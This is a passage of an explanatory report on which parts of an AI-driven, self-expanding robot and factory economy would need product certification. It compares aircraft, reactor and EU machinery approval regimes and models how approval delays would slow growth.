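# Which parts of a self-expanding robot, factory and energy economy need product certification

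## The growth loop and the kinds of approval hardware can need

Researchers who study the economics of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use the term "industrial explosion" for rapid, compounding growth in physical output once machines can build and run more machines without human labour. Robots would build factories, the factories would build robots, and output would double every year or two instead of every few decades. Product certification rules determine whether a maker can sell a new design on its own assurance that it complies or must first get approval from a regulator or test laboratory. A new type of airliner can wait five years or more for that approval, while a maker can sell a new lathe in the United States or the European Union without outside approval. Certification could therefore slow an industrial explosion a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which hardware the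 growth relies on.

### How the loop closes

Machines have been taking over factory work for two centuries without causing explosive growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) explains that human labour has always complemented machines, so a firm that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to work with them. If AI and dextrous robots can replace almost all skilled labour, that shortage ends. The material economy could then extract its own raw materials, make parts, assemble robots, build factories and power plants, and produce the chips for the AI that controls the robots. The growth loop is the set of industries whose outputs are used to expand that same set. It includes robots, machinery, chips, materials, power, buildings and freight. Each industry or type of hardware in the loop is a link.

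Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar sketch three likely stages of growth in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). At first AI systems only direct human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones and take advice in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a one-time gain of about tenfold from more productive workers (a factor of two), better-run firms (three) and office workers who move into manual jobs (two). The growth loop itself begins in the second stage, with fully autonomous robot factories. No single robot would copy itself, but an array of factories would reproduce as a whole by making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger structures and doubling times might fall to days or weeks, as they do for fruit flies and rats. Certification matters mostly for the robot factories, because AI-directed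 workers can use equipment that is already on sale and nanoscale factories don't exist yet.

The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots that make robots could double in about one year with today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour. They reach this estimate in two ways. First, US manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half of its physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years, and better management by AI might shorten that by a factor of two to four. Second, a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of manual work a year would pay for itself in about five months. Building new factories quickly costs far more than renting space in old ones, which raises this second estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour lowers it to about one. These estimates are imprecise.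 Davidson and Hadshar call their text a rough research note, and its appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years" for the real world.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts from firmer evidence, the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, found that if fully automated, US production methods could double output roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction time included. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital, because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. Robots can staff them, and a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labour would pay for itself in six weeks.

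Binder's longer post, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, breaks down the output of an economy that grows as fast as these methods allow.

| Industry | Share of US output today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
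| Robot manufacturing | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The shares are in current dollars, and prices would shift a great deal as the makeup of the economy changed, so they are only a guide to what matters. Buildings and ordinary machinery make up more than a third of the total. Robots, the only really new product, make up just over 1%, though nothing else in the table grows this way without them. Binder also holds technology fixed, so almost every machine in the calculation is a design that firms already make and sell, with any approvals granted long ago. The new designs are the robots and the unstaffed plants, and later any improvements AI engineers make.

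Economists disagree about how fast the loop would grow. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation of production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did the research. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that "weak links" limit explosive growth, because when tasks depend on one another, the ones that improve least hold back the rest. Their paper is about automation, not law, but a compulsory, unavoidable approval that takes years would have much the same effect, even if robots did all the work.

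### From no check to a licence

Controls on new hardware differ most in who has the power to refuse.

| Control | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No prior check | The maker simply sells; courts and inspectors act after harm or a complaint | A drill bit for a machine tool |
| Self-declaration | The maker assesses its own product against the law and signs for it; authorities check afterwards, if at all | A lathe with a CE mark, sold in the EU |
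| Third-party listing | A test laboratory publishes a statement that a product type meets a safety standard, and inspects the factory to keep the statement valid | A rooftop solar inverter in the US |
| Type approval | An authority approves a design, after which the maker may build copies without separate approval | A car model in the EU |
| Licence | An authority allows a named operator to build or run a particular installation | A nuclear power reactor |
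| Site permit | An authority allows a firm to build or run a plant at a given place | An air-pollution permit for a chip factory |
| Private qualification | A customer runs its own tests before it relies on a tool, part or process | A chipmaker's trials of a new etching machine |

Pre-market approval is a decision that a maker must obtain from a public authority or an accredited body before anyone may sell or use the product. Type approval is the standard case, and a reactor licence has the same effect. A listing counts only where a law or an electrical code makes it compulsory. Self-declaration does not count, even if it takes months of tests and paperwork, because no outsider can withhold consent. Private qualification does not count either, because when one chipmaker keeps a new tool on trial for a year, no law stops a competitor from using the same tool in the meantime.

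A link escapes certification when a firm may lawfully put the first unit of a new design to work without pre-market approval. Engineers learn from that first unit, and if they can run it, find its faults and build a better one the next month, designs can improve as fast as the factory can build them. A machine that escapes certification can still injure someone, and the firm is then subject to workplace inspections, recalls and lawsuits.

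How much a control can slow a link depends on four questions:

- Who decides: the maker, a private laboratory or a public authority?
- Does the decision come before first use or after it?
- Does it cover a design once, or must every unit go through it?
- Does more money buy more approvals?

A two-year wait to approve a design delays growth only once, even if the maker then builds a million copies, while a two-month wait for every unit or plant delays each round of growth. How the approving body is funded also matters, because an industrial explosion would multiply the number of applications. Test laboratories are businesses and can hire staff and open new sites when orders rise. A public authority depends on its budget and a small pool of specialists, so even an applicant with a billion dollars to spend may have to wait for the same few engineers.

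### The aircraft type certificate

New aircraft sit near the strict end on all four questions. *How it Works* (2026), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a seven-phase process. The maker applies for a type certificate, which approves the design, and a production certificate, which approves the manufacturing. The FAA then sets the certification basis, the exact rules the design must meet, and writes special conditions for novel features that existing rules do not fit. The FAA and the maker agree how the maker will prove compliance with each rule, by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. FAA staff audit the factory, inspect prototypes and oversee flight tests before issuing the type certificate and, after a further review, the production certificate. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, so approval covers the design, the factory and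 every unit.

The FAA says that certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine years, and an amended type typically three to five. Boeing's 737 MAX, an amended type, took about five years, from January 2012 to March 2017. An economy that doubled every two years would grow more than fivefold in five years, the shortest time the FAA gives for a new type.

Designs that fit no existing category fare worse. Joby Aviation, which makes electric air taxis that take off vertically (eVTOLs), applied to the FAA for a type certificate on 2 November 2018. Applications lapse after three years, so Joby had to ask for an extension. The FAA set the rules the aircraft had to meet in its *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024), more than five years after Joby applied. As of 1 December 2026, no eVTOL had earned an FAA type certificate, according to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026). Joby and its rival Archer have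 moved their first passenger operations to 2027, as Ryan (2026) reported in *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*.

Heavy spending has not made certification much faster. Early analysts thought that certifying an eVTOL might cost up to $1 billion. The Air Current judged that the figure could be quite a bit higher, citing the German developer Lilium, which had lost about $1.02 billion by the end of 2022. Those losses cover all of the company's work, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of certification. The shortage of qualified reviewers is better documented. *Electric Aircraft* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, says that two FAA certification branches were short of eight people with experience in electric propulsion in July 2025. By March 2026 the FAA had issued airworthiness criteria for two of the 14 eVTOL projects before it, although it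 told the auditors that staffing was not delaying electric projects.

For familiar technology, the FAA delegates checks to qualified people, often the manufacturer's own employees, so that it can handle more work than its own staff could. It does not delegate on electric propulsion because it wants more experience with the technology first, and its policy bars delegates from writing special conditions. The process is therefore slowest for new designs.

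The US has begun limited reforms to aircraft certification. A June 2025 executive order created a pilot programme that lets electric and hybrid aircraft fly real missions before certification. AIN reports that in 2026 they carried a pig heart, pharmaceuticals and disaster-response gear. The government chose the eight projects that take part, so the programme is not a general way around certification. The FAA is also considering standing airworthiness standards for eVTOLs so that it would not have to write criteria for each design, but GAO found no expected date for them. A bill in Congress would direct the agency to rely on industry-written standards and to estimate its response times, according to Gulf News' *eVTOL aircraft, aka air taxis, face delays in the US*.

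### The US reactor licence

A power reactor needs a different kind of approval, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each plant for a particular operator and site. The operator can get a construction permit first and an operating licence later, or apply for one combined licence. A reactor designer can also have a standard design certified in advance, which settles most questions about the design once, but each later application must still cover the site and the operator. Even with a certified design, there is therefore a one-off delay for the certification and a further delay for each plant's licence.

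The combined licence for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took about four years, from 2008 to 2012, and construction then took more than a decade. NuScale, which designs small reactors, applied for design certification at the end of 2016 and received it in January 2023. The company said it spent more than $500 million on the application. The NRC also bills applicants for its reviewers' hours.

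Recent reviews have gone faster. NRC staff finished the safety review for TerraPower's construction permit in Wyoming in December 2025, about 18 months after they accepted the application. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which limits decisions on building and operating any new reactor to 18 months. It also sets November 2026 as the date for final rules and requires the NRC to prepare for licensing small reactors in high volume with standardised applications. An 18-month review would be much shorter than the Vogtle and NuScale reviews. But the economy doubles in about the same time in Binder's estimates, and the operator would still have to build the plant after the review.

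### Whether aircraft and reactors are optional

The claim to test is that the growth loop can run on lightly regulated hardware, so new aircraft and new reactors are optional for rapid expansion. They could still be useful. Binder lists nuclear plants alongside solar panels and batteries as replacements for fossil fuels, and manufacturers can keep building aircraft types that are already certified. The claim fails if any essential link depends on hardware that needs slow prior approval and has no substitute. Binder's table offers initial support for the claim, since construction, machinery, metals and vehicles dominate it, but the table covers only the largest industries, and everything else could still depend on a small one.

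Writers on the industrial explosion have mostly addressed the broader question of whether any regulation could stop it. Binder expects rules to slow deployment but thinks stopping it completely would be very hard, because the build-out would move to whichever state or country allowed it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue similarly, and Forethought's notes to a podcast with Binder describe roughly annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". This argument about political pressure gives a reason to think that governments would eventually relax costly rules, but it doesn't establish which rules would constrain the build-out first or for how long.

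A link that needs no product certification still needs site permits. A firm may fill a factory with machine tools that no authority has examined and still have to wait for permission to put up the building or release fumes from it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives lead times of one to three years for new power plants and high-tech factories, excluding permitting delays. Construction can be much faster than that. *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that Tesla's Shanghai factory was built in 168 days. At that speed, a permit that takes a year takes longer than the construction. The wait recurs because each new plant needs its own permission, and construction would be about a fifth of the economy's output.

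## How much an approval delay at one link slows the whole loop

A year's wait for a permit or test certificate does more harm the faster the economy is growing. At 3% annual growth, a machine left idle for a year costs its owner little more than a year's interest. If output doubles every year, the same machine could have helped build a second one in that time. Binder's model of a fully automated economy estimates how fast the growth loop could run, and a short extension of it shows how much of that growth a delay would remove.

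### From purchase records to a growth rate

The input-output tables behind Binder's estimates come from a survey of businesses that the US Census Bureau runs every five years. Binder explains that companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Binder's longer post uses these records to calculate three numbers for each dollar of an industry's annual output: the inputs it uses up, the capital it needs in place, and the capital that wears out each year. The capital totals about $34 trillion, including the public roads, water systems and power utilities that firms rely on.

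To see how such numbers determine a growth rate, suppose an economy has a single industry, in which each dollar of annual output uses up 50 cents of inputs and wears out 10 cents of capital. That leaves 40 cents to invest. If 50 cents of capital can produce one more dollar a year, investing the 40 cents adds 80 cents of annual output. The economy then grows at a rate of 0.8 a year, which multiplies output by 2.2 in twelve months with continuous compounding.

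With hundreds of industries the surplus must also consist of the right things, since nobody can build a lathe factory out of spare shoes. Let x be the list of every industry's output, and let the tables A, D and B hold the inputs, the wear and the capital per dollar of output. If firms reinvest everything and all industries grow at the same rate g, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Output on the left covers inputs, replacements and new capital on the right. This is an eigenvalue problem, and solving it means finding a mix of outputs that can reproduce itself on a larger scale in the same proportions. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that exactly one such mix has positive output in every industry. Its growth rate, the eigenvalue, is the fastest the economy can sustain. Binder names this rate after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute it.

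Binder's results change as the assumptions become more realistic. Each row below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free, plants run as they do today | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Firms pay for robots and computing | 0.56 | 15 months |
| Plants run at emergency utilisation | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining gets harder, new capital takes time to install | 0.59 | 14 months |
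| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Emergency utilisation is a Census Bureau benchmark for the output that plants could sustain in a national emergency. The fourth row is for a case where mining needs twice as much capital as today, equipment takes a month to come into service and structures take six months. The last row depends on how much people choose to save, which Binder considers very uncertain.

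When the economy produces the mix of goods that lets it grow fastest, its output is mainly construction, machinery and metals. Buildings and other structures make up roughly half of all capital, so a delay to them affects about half of what the economy has to copy.

### A delay on all new capital

The third part of Binder's series includes a toy model that isolates the effect of waiting. Capital produces new capital at a rate k, and owners reinvest all of it. Without delay the economy grows at k. Now let every new machine wait L years before it starts work. The machines that start today come from the output of L years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(gL), so

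g = k · e^(−gL)

The growth rate appears on both sides because faster growth makes each year of waiting more expensive. The equation has no simple solution, but a computer can solve it in an instant. The worked figures from here on are illustrative arithmetic and not Binder's own results. They start from k = 0.8, close to Binder's rate at emergency utilisation. A delay of half a year on all capital cuts growth to 0.59, one year cuts it to 0.49 and two years to 0.38. The doubling time rises from about 10 months to 14, 17 and 22 months. (Binder also arrives at 0.59 after allowing for lags and depletion, but that is a coincidence.)

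Long delays also reduce the benefit of better technology. Without a delay, doubling k to 1.6 doubles the growth rate, but with a two-year delay on all capital, it raises growth only from 0.38 to 0.54. A recurring delay that an economy can tolerate with present methods would therefore reduce growth by more as its methods improved.

Delays do more damage at the start of an industrial explosion, when the machines that make machines are scarce. Binder's second part computes the fastest route from the present US economy to the mix that grows best. If the economy reinvests half its output and runs its plants at emergency utilisation, the output of its utilities doubles in 2.6 years with no lag. The doubling takes 4.3 years if all new capital is delayed by half a year, and 5.8 years if it is delayed by a year, so a one-year lag adds more than three years. With the half-year lag, the second doubling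 takes 2.3 years.

The value of L depends on when a firm commits its resources. A factory that takes six months to build ties up its materials for about three months on average, because they keep arriving until just before it opens. A finished machine waiting for an inspector ties up its full value. A permit application filed before construction may tie up only the land and the fees, and a firm that can predict its needs can file early. The equation therefore overstates the harm from a slow but predictable site permit. It fits best where finished equipment must wait for a test or a licence.

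### A delay at one link

Most approvals cover only some kinds of hardware. Suppose that a share s of capital, by value, must wait L years and the rest goes to work at once. By the time the delayed machines start work, the economy will be e^(gL) times larger, so firms must already be building them at e^(gL) times the rate they would otherwise need. Each dollar of delayed capital then burdens the economy as much as e^(gL) dollars of ordinary capital, which gives

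g = k / (s · e^(gL) + 1 − s)

The same reasoning reproduces the result of Binder's full model fairly well. If half of all capital waits six months and the other half waits 1.2 months, this reasoning gives growth of 0.65, compared with 0.63 in Binder's 398-industry calculation with the same lags.

The table shows the growth rate for different combinations, again starting from 0.8.

| Share of capital that waits | Half a year | One year | Two years | Five years |
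|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| All | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

A two-year wait for every unit of a link that makes up 5% of capital lengthens the doubling time from about ten months to twelve. That slowdown is noticeable but far too small to prevent an industrial explosion. A five-year wait on the same link slows growth far more, almost as much as a one-year wait on everything. The FAA takes five to nine years to certify a new aircraft type, but this delay applies to the design, and later copies do not repeat it.

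The row for half of all capital roughly represents structures. A one-year wait on every building, with the materials already committed, would cut growth to 0.58, a larger drop than a two-year wait would cause at a link with 5% of capital. Site permits could therefore slow the loop more than most product rules, unless firms can apply well before construction.

These figures assume that firms wait for approval, but often they could buy an approved alternative instead. With a two-year delay on 5% of capital, e^(gL) is about 4, so the alternative would be the better choice even at three times the price. If it needs 20% more capital to do the same work, the economy's total capital requirement rises by only 1%, and growth falls from 0.8 to 0.79, however long approval of the original product takes.

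Binder's treatment of copper gives an example of such a cap for a material shortage. Copper ores get poorer as mining expands, but aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium conductor needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one and weighs half as much, and motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times larger. Firms would accept the extra bulk long before they let a copper shortage stop them from building. Similarly, an older robot arm or transformer that is already approved could substitute for a newer one awaiting approval.

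Approved hardware that now serves consumers could also move into the growth loop, which would help for a while and give firms time to get a new design approved or to engineer around the old one. Binder describes a similar effect with labor. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could move to that one.

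A small link can therefore hold back the loop only if nothing else can replace it. Even then, firms can order further ahead and growth continues at a lower rate, provided that the approving body can keep up. The equation does not cover an authority that can approve only a fixed number of units or sites each year. The link would then expand by the same amount every year while demand for it compounded, and it would eventually limit the growth of everything that depends on it. Some analysts suspect that advanced chips are a bottleneck of this kind, though because production expands slowly rather than because of approvals.

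### A delay once per design

A one-off delay works differently because it applies once to a new design, not to each copy. In the worst case, the new design has no substitute and the whole build-out waits for it. After a two-year delay, an economy growing at 0.8 a year would still grow just as fast, but it would reach every level of output two years late. At each later date, its output would be a fifth of what it would otherwise have been. Binder treats the slow spread of new technology as this kind of delay, and considers a few years of it unimportant when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. The same delay could matter a great deal to competing countries. Binder also notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

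A new design usually improves on one already in use. Suppose a better robot would raise growth from 0.8 to 0.9 but spends two years in approval. Factories keep building the old model meanwhile, and the economy ends up about 18% smaller than it would have been without the delay. The gap stays at about 18% afterwards, since both versions of the economy grow at 0.9 once the new robot is on sale.

A one-time approval delay for each new design can still slow improvement, because engineers learn from running the first unit. If they could produce a new version every month but had to wait two years for permission to use each one, a cycle of learning would take 25 months instead of one. Models that were already approved would keep multiplying at their old rate in the meantime.

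Rules that confine the build-out to a few permissive places also act like a one-off delay. In another of Binder's toy models, investors divert part of today's economy into a separate automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If they divert 13% of GDP each year, total output doubles in about five years. If they divert 0.1%, it takes about twelve. Cutting the investment 130-fold therefore delays that doubling by about seven years but doesn't change the automated sector's long-run growth rate.

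### Where regulation enters Binder's estimates

Binder's third part gives each industry its own lag and examines how fast the economy could grow if it also changed its methods. Its fast scenario removes all regulatory and administrative time and shortens construction and installation to the fastest times demonstrated, with robot crews working around the clock. Some physical limits remain, such as the time it takes for concrete to harden and for a chip factory to bring its share of working chips up to standard.

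Even these compressed lags slow growth. Once firms stop paying for offices, driver's cabs and other things that only human workers need, the economy could grow at about 1.15 a year with no lags, according to the fourth part of the series. With the compressed lags, it grows at 0.88. Any approval time would add to these lags.

The published calculations only partly support the claim, made in the notes to Forethought's podcast with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, that roughly annual doubling would survive heavy regulation. The calculations use the accounts of US firms in 2017, which already had to meet product, workplace and pollution rules, so the data include the cost of compliance. They also include the cost of waiting, but understate it for a fast-growing economy. Binder notes that at a 5% cost of capital, a two-year lag adds about 10% to the effective cost of a factory. In an economy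 growing at 0.8 a year, the same lag would multiply that cost about fivefold. The first part corrects for this with lags for construction and installation but has no separate term for approvals, and the fast scenario in the third part sets the lags to zero, so neither calculation tests the effect of heavy regulation.

The third part also leaves out the backlogs of several years for aircraft, turbines and transformers, on the grounds that they reflect the length of the queue, not the time needed to build each unit. Leaving out the queue is reasonable for a manufacturer, which can add production lines, but less reasonable for a public authority that is short of reviewers.

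Binder's higher growth rates also depend more on new designs. In the third part, the central estimate is between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Some of the extra speed comes from cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because an economy that doubles every year gains little from a machine built to last thirty years. Some comes from a return to older methods that used more labour and less machinery, which would suit an economy with cheap robot workers. For 97 industries, Binder's model uses the cheapest recipe from five sets of US tables between 1947 and 2017.

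Both changes could run into rules that the 2017 economy had already satisfied. Redesigned equipment would need fresh approval in any link that requires certification, and Binder's engineering estimates keep aircraft close to their present designs partly because aircraft need FAA certification. A steel mill built to a 1947 recipe might also have trouble getting an air-pollution permit today. Strict certification would then hold the loop closer to the growth rate that existing designs allow, about 0.6 a year after lags and depletion, which is still a doubling every 14 months.

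### Doubts about the model

Binder's basic estimate assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017. This probably makes the estimate too low, since firms in an economy this different would soon drop methods that no longer suited them. But the assumption is convenient for questions about certification, because most of the machines it covers are already on sale.

The tables also record dollar values rather than the particular objects factories need. Binder answers that a change in price levels does not alter the computed growth rate, because it rescales the inputs and outputs of the same physical production process. Binder also reports that Leontief used input-output tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Calculations for 18 OECD countries give growth rates broadly similar to the American one.

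The tables still average over individual parts, since a row for electronics or machinery combines thousands of products. A valve worth a few dollars can stop a million-dollar machine if no approved alternative exists. But the valve's share of capital would be almost zero, so the formula for a single link would show almost no harm from a delay in approving it. The tables can be used to rank industries by weight, but finding parts that have no substitute requires examining the hardware.

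A broader objection is that an industrial explosion, though possible, may never happen. Grilo comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026, a repost of the podcast page) that Binder's analyses show an explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. Economists who have made forecasts expect much slower growth. Moll and Imas describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), yet they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a baseline. Even the "extreme" scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reaches only 15% a year by 2030.

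These forecasts concern GDP over a set period, and in the extreme scenario AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, whereas Binder computes the growth of physical output after machines have taken over all work, including physical work. Binder argues that a forecast of slow growth is in effect a forecast that full automation will not happen. Grilo's point still holds, because Binder's figure is a maximum rate rather than a prediction.

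Certification delays would seriously slow growth only if the loop can run about as fast as Binder calculates. In an economy whose capital could grow at 0.15 a year, a two-year wait on all of that capital would reduce growth to 0.12, and the same wait on a link that makes up 5% of it would make almost no difference.

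## Industrial robots and machine tools: conformity declared by the maker

Machinery and robots would together make up almost a fifth of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. This includes machine tools, which are machines such as lathes, milling machines and presses that shape parts for other machines. In the European Union (EU), the maker of a new machine tool or industrial robot normally decides for itself whether the design meets safety law and signs a declaration that it does. The exceptions are a short list of machines that need an outside assessment, including some robots that rely on machine learning to avoid injuring people.

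The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Machines placed on the market under the old directive before then may stay on sale. The published text gave the start date as 14 January, but IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists a correction.

### From risk assessment to CE mark

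A maker starts from the regulation's essential health and safety requirements, which set goals and let the maker choose how to meet them. For example, a machine must not start unexpectedly, and a fault in its control system must not create a hazard. Where the state of the art cannot yet meet a goal, the maker must come as close to it as possible.

The maker then assesses the risks. It defines the machine's intended use and foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards, and estimates how likely and how severe an injury would be. It must design hazards out where it can, then add guards or other protection, and only then warn users about the risks that remain. On a lathe, a warning sign alone would not be enough, so the maker might enclose the spinning workpiece behind a door that stops the machine when someone opens it.

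The maker collects the design documents and the evidence of compliance in a technical file, which it must keep for at least ten years. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the machine's compliance, and puts the CE mark on the machine. Nobody outside the firm has to read the file before then. National authorities can demand the file later, and can also demand the source code if they need it to check safety.

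Most makers take the technical detail from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies draft at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a machine built to it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong. Standards are voluntary, so a maker can choose a different solution and justify it in the technical file. Makers of new kinds of machine may need to do this, because standards are usually published years after the first products. If the standards bodies fail to produce a standard, the Commission can write common specifications with the same legal effect.

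Firms that sell robot arms do even less. Many arms leave the factory with no gripper and no particular task, and the law treats such an arm as partly completed machinery, because it cannot yet perform a specific application. Its maker prepares a technical file and assembly instructions and signs a declaration of incorporation in place of the declaration of conformity. No notified body takes part. (An arm that has all its hardware and lacks only the software for its intended application counts as a complete machine.)

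Suppose an integrator, a firm that builds production lines from bought-in parts, puts this arm into a fenced cell with a gripper, a conveyor and a gate that stops everything when opened. The cell is a complete machine, and the integrator is its manufacturer. The integrator must assess the hazards that arise when the parts work together, such as the arm crushing someone against the conveyor, then sign the declaration and affix the CE mark. It can start the cell the same day.

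### The machines that need an outside assessment

The exceptions are in the regulation's Annex I, which has two parts.

| Type of machinery | Who assesses it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I, Part A (6 categories) | Always a notified body | Vehicle lifts, learned safety systems |
| Annex I, Part B (19 categories) | The maker, if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | Hand-fed saws and presses, devices that detect people |
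| All other machinery | The maker | Lathes, milling machines, fenced robot cells |

Four of the Part A categories have little to do with the growth loop. They are removable shafts that carry power from a tractor or other vehicle to a machine, the guards for those shafts, lifts for servicing vehicles, and portable tools that fire a cartridge to drive in a fixing. The other two cover machine learning that performs a safety function, whether sold separately as a safety component or built into a machine.

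Part B consists largely of machines that have long injured people's hands, including woodworking saws, planers and metal presses. Many of its entries apply only to machines that people load or unload by hand. A press designed solely for a robot to feed falls outside the entry for presses, so automation moves some machine tools out of Part B into the group that makers can always assess themselves.

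Part B also covers some safety parts used in robot cells, such as devices that detect people and logic units that carry out safety functions. Their makers must apply the relevant standards in full or go to a notified body. A light curtain, which stops a machine when someone breaks its beam, has normally been through this process before an integrator buys it.

Makers can assess Part B products themselves only if the Commission has cited suitable standards under the new regulation. In April 2026 the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, heard that the first such citation was a priority but had not yet been made. *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a summary of the meeting by the construction-equipment trade association CECE, adds that the Commission wants to carry over the vast majority of existing standards. Without a suitable cited standard, makers of hand-fed presses would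 have to go to notified bodies. Makers of lathes and fenced cells would not be delayed, because they can self-declare without one.

Where a notified body is necessary, the maker can choose among three procedures. In a type examination, the body examines and certifies the design, and the maker then builds copies under its own production controls, so the delay occurs only once. Under full quality assurance, the body approves the maker's quality system and keeps monitoring it. Unit verification requires a certificate for each machine, which may suit a one-off installation but would repeatedly delay a mass producer. Like other private test laboratories, notified bodies can hire more staff when demand grows.

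IBF Solutions describes a 2024 amendment to EU law that lets a member state authorise a machine before the notified body has finished assessing it. The amendment applies only during an internal market emergency and only to goods that the Commission has classed as crisis-relevant, so a firm could not use it just because it wanted to expand quickly.

### When a robot's AI needs certification

Part A applies only when a system uses machine learning, has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and performs a safety function, so a robot does not need a notified body just because AI controls it. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk.

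In the fenced cell, the integrator could replace the arm's fixed program with a neural network that recognises parts and plans each grasp. A mistake by the network might make the arm throw a part across the cell. But the fence and the gate protect people, so the network has no safety function and the integrator can still declare the conformity of the whole cell.

A humanoid robot that works in the open among people is harder to classify. Suppose its maker trains a vision system to recognise people and stop the robot before it touches them. Stopping the robot is a protective measure, so the vision system performs a safety function. If the system is also self-evolving, it belongs in Part A and the maker needs a notified body to assess it. The notified body assesses only the vision system, and the maker still assesses the legs, hands and motors, and the separate network that decides how to do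 the work.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A vision system that keeps learning after sale clearly qualifies, but most makers train their networks beforehand and then freeze them. Intertek (2025), a testing company, calls this a grey area and concludes, in an article also carried by Cristal Standards (2025), that frozen networks probably count too. Testing companies would gain work from that reading, but the regulation's preamble gives it some support. The preamble justifies outside assessment by the opacity of these systems and their dependence on data, and freezing a network changes neither. However, it exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving", and a frozen network has stopped learning. But it also describes the exempt software as programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, which fits a trained network poorly.

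Official guidance may settle the matter. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) include a sheet on the two machine-learning categories. According to IBF Solutions, the Commission planned to publish its guide to the regulation in the last quarter of 2026.

If frozen networks do count, a robot maker can still avoid or shorten the wait in several ways. It can buy a learned safety component that a notified body has already assessed, because building such a component into a robot does not by itself trigger a second assessment. It can detect people with a conventional laser scanner that runs fixed software. Or it can sell the robot for use behind a fence and an interlocked gate that keep people out while it runs, which suits an unstaffed factory well.

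A maker that does use a learned safety system can keep improving the rest of the robot while a notified body examines that system. If each new version took six months to approve, the robots' safety vision system would be six months out of date, but the maker could still change the robots' hands or planning software every week. Under EU type examination, a change that could affect compliance normally goes back to the notified body, so every significant update to the safety system would face this delay.

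A maker that declares conformity itself must still meet the rules' requirements. The control system of a self-evolving machine must keep it within a "defined task and movement space", which is awkward for a humanoid that its owner can ask to do almost anything. The maker has to decide how broadly it can define the task and still show that the robot is safe. The robot standards will influence that judgment.

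### Machines built for the maker's own use, and later changes

Many firms in an industrial explosion would use the robots they build instead of selling them. The European Union still treats such a firm as a manufacturer, so it must complete the assessment, sign the declaration and affix the CE mark before first using the robot. Most machines need no certification, but a notified body must certify any robot that has a safety system listed in Part A, even if the firm never sells it.

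The regulation does not apply to machines specially designed and built for research and used temporarily in laboratories. A firm can therefore test a series of prototype robots there without completing the procedure for any of them, but it cannot run a production line under this exemption.

A machine that is changed after it enters service needs a new conformity assessment only if the change is a "substantial modification". To count as one, the change must be one that the original maker did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also call for either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

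Retraining the network that picks parts in the fenced cell would rarely meet this definition. Installing a much faster arm might, if the gate then had to stop the arm sooner and the integrator had to rework the safety controls. Whoever makes the change becomes the manufacturer of the affected part and declares its conformity, without repeating the tests on the rest of the line. Makers can also include planned software updates in the original risk assessment, which allows frequent improvements.

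### The 2026 change to the AI Act

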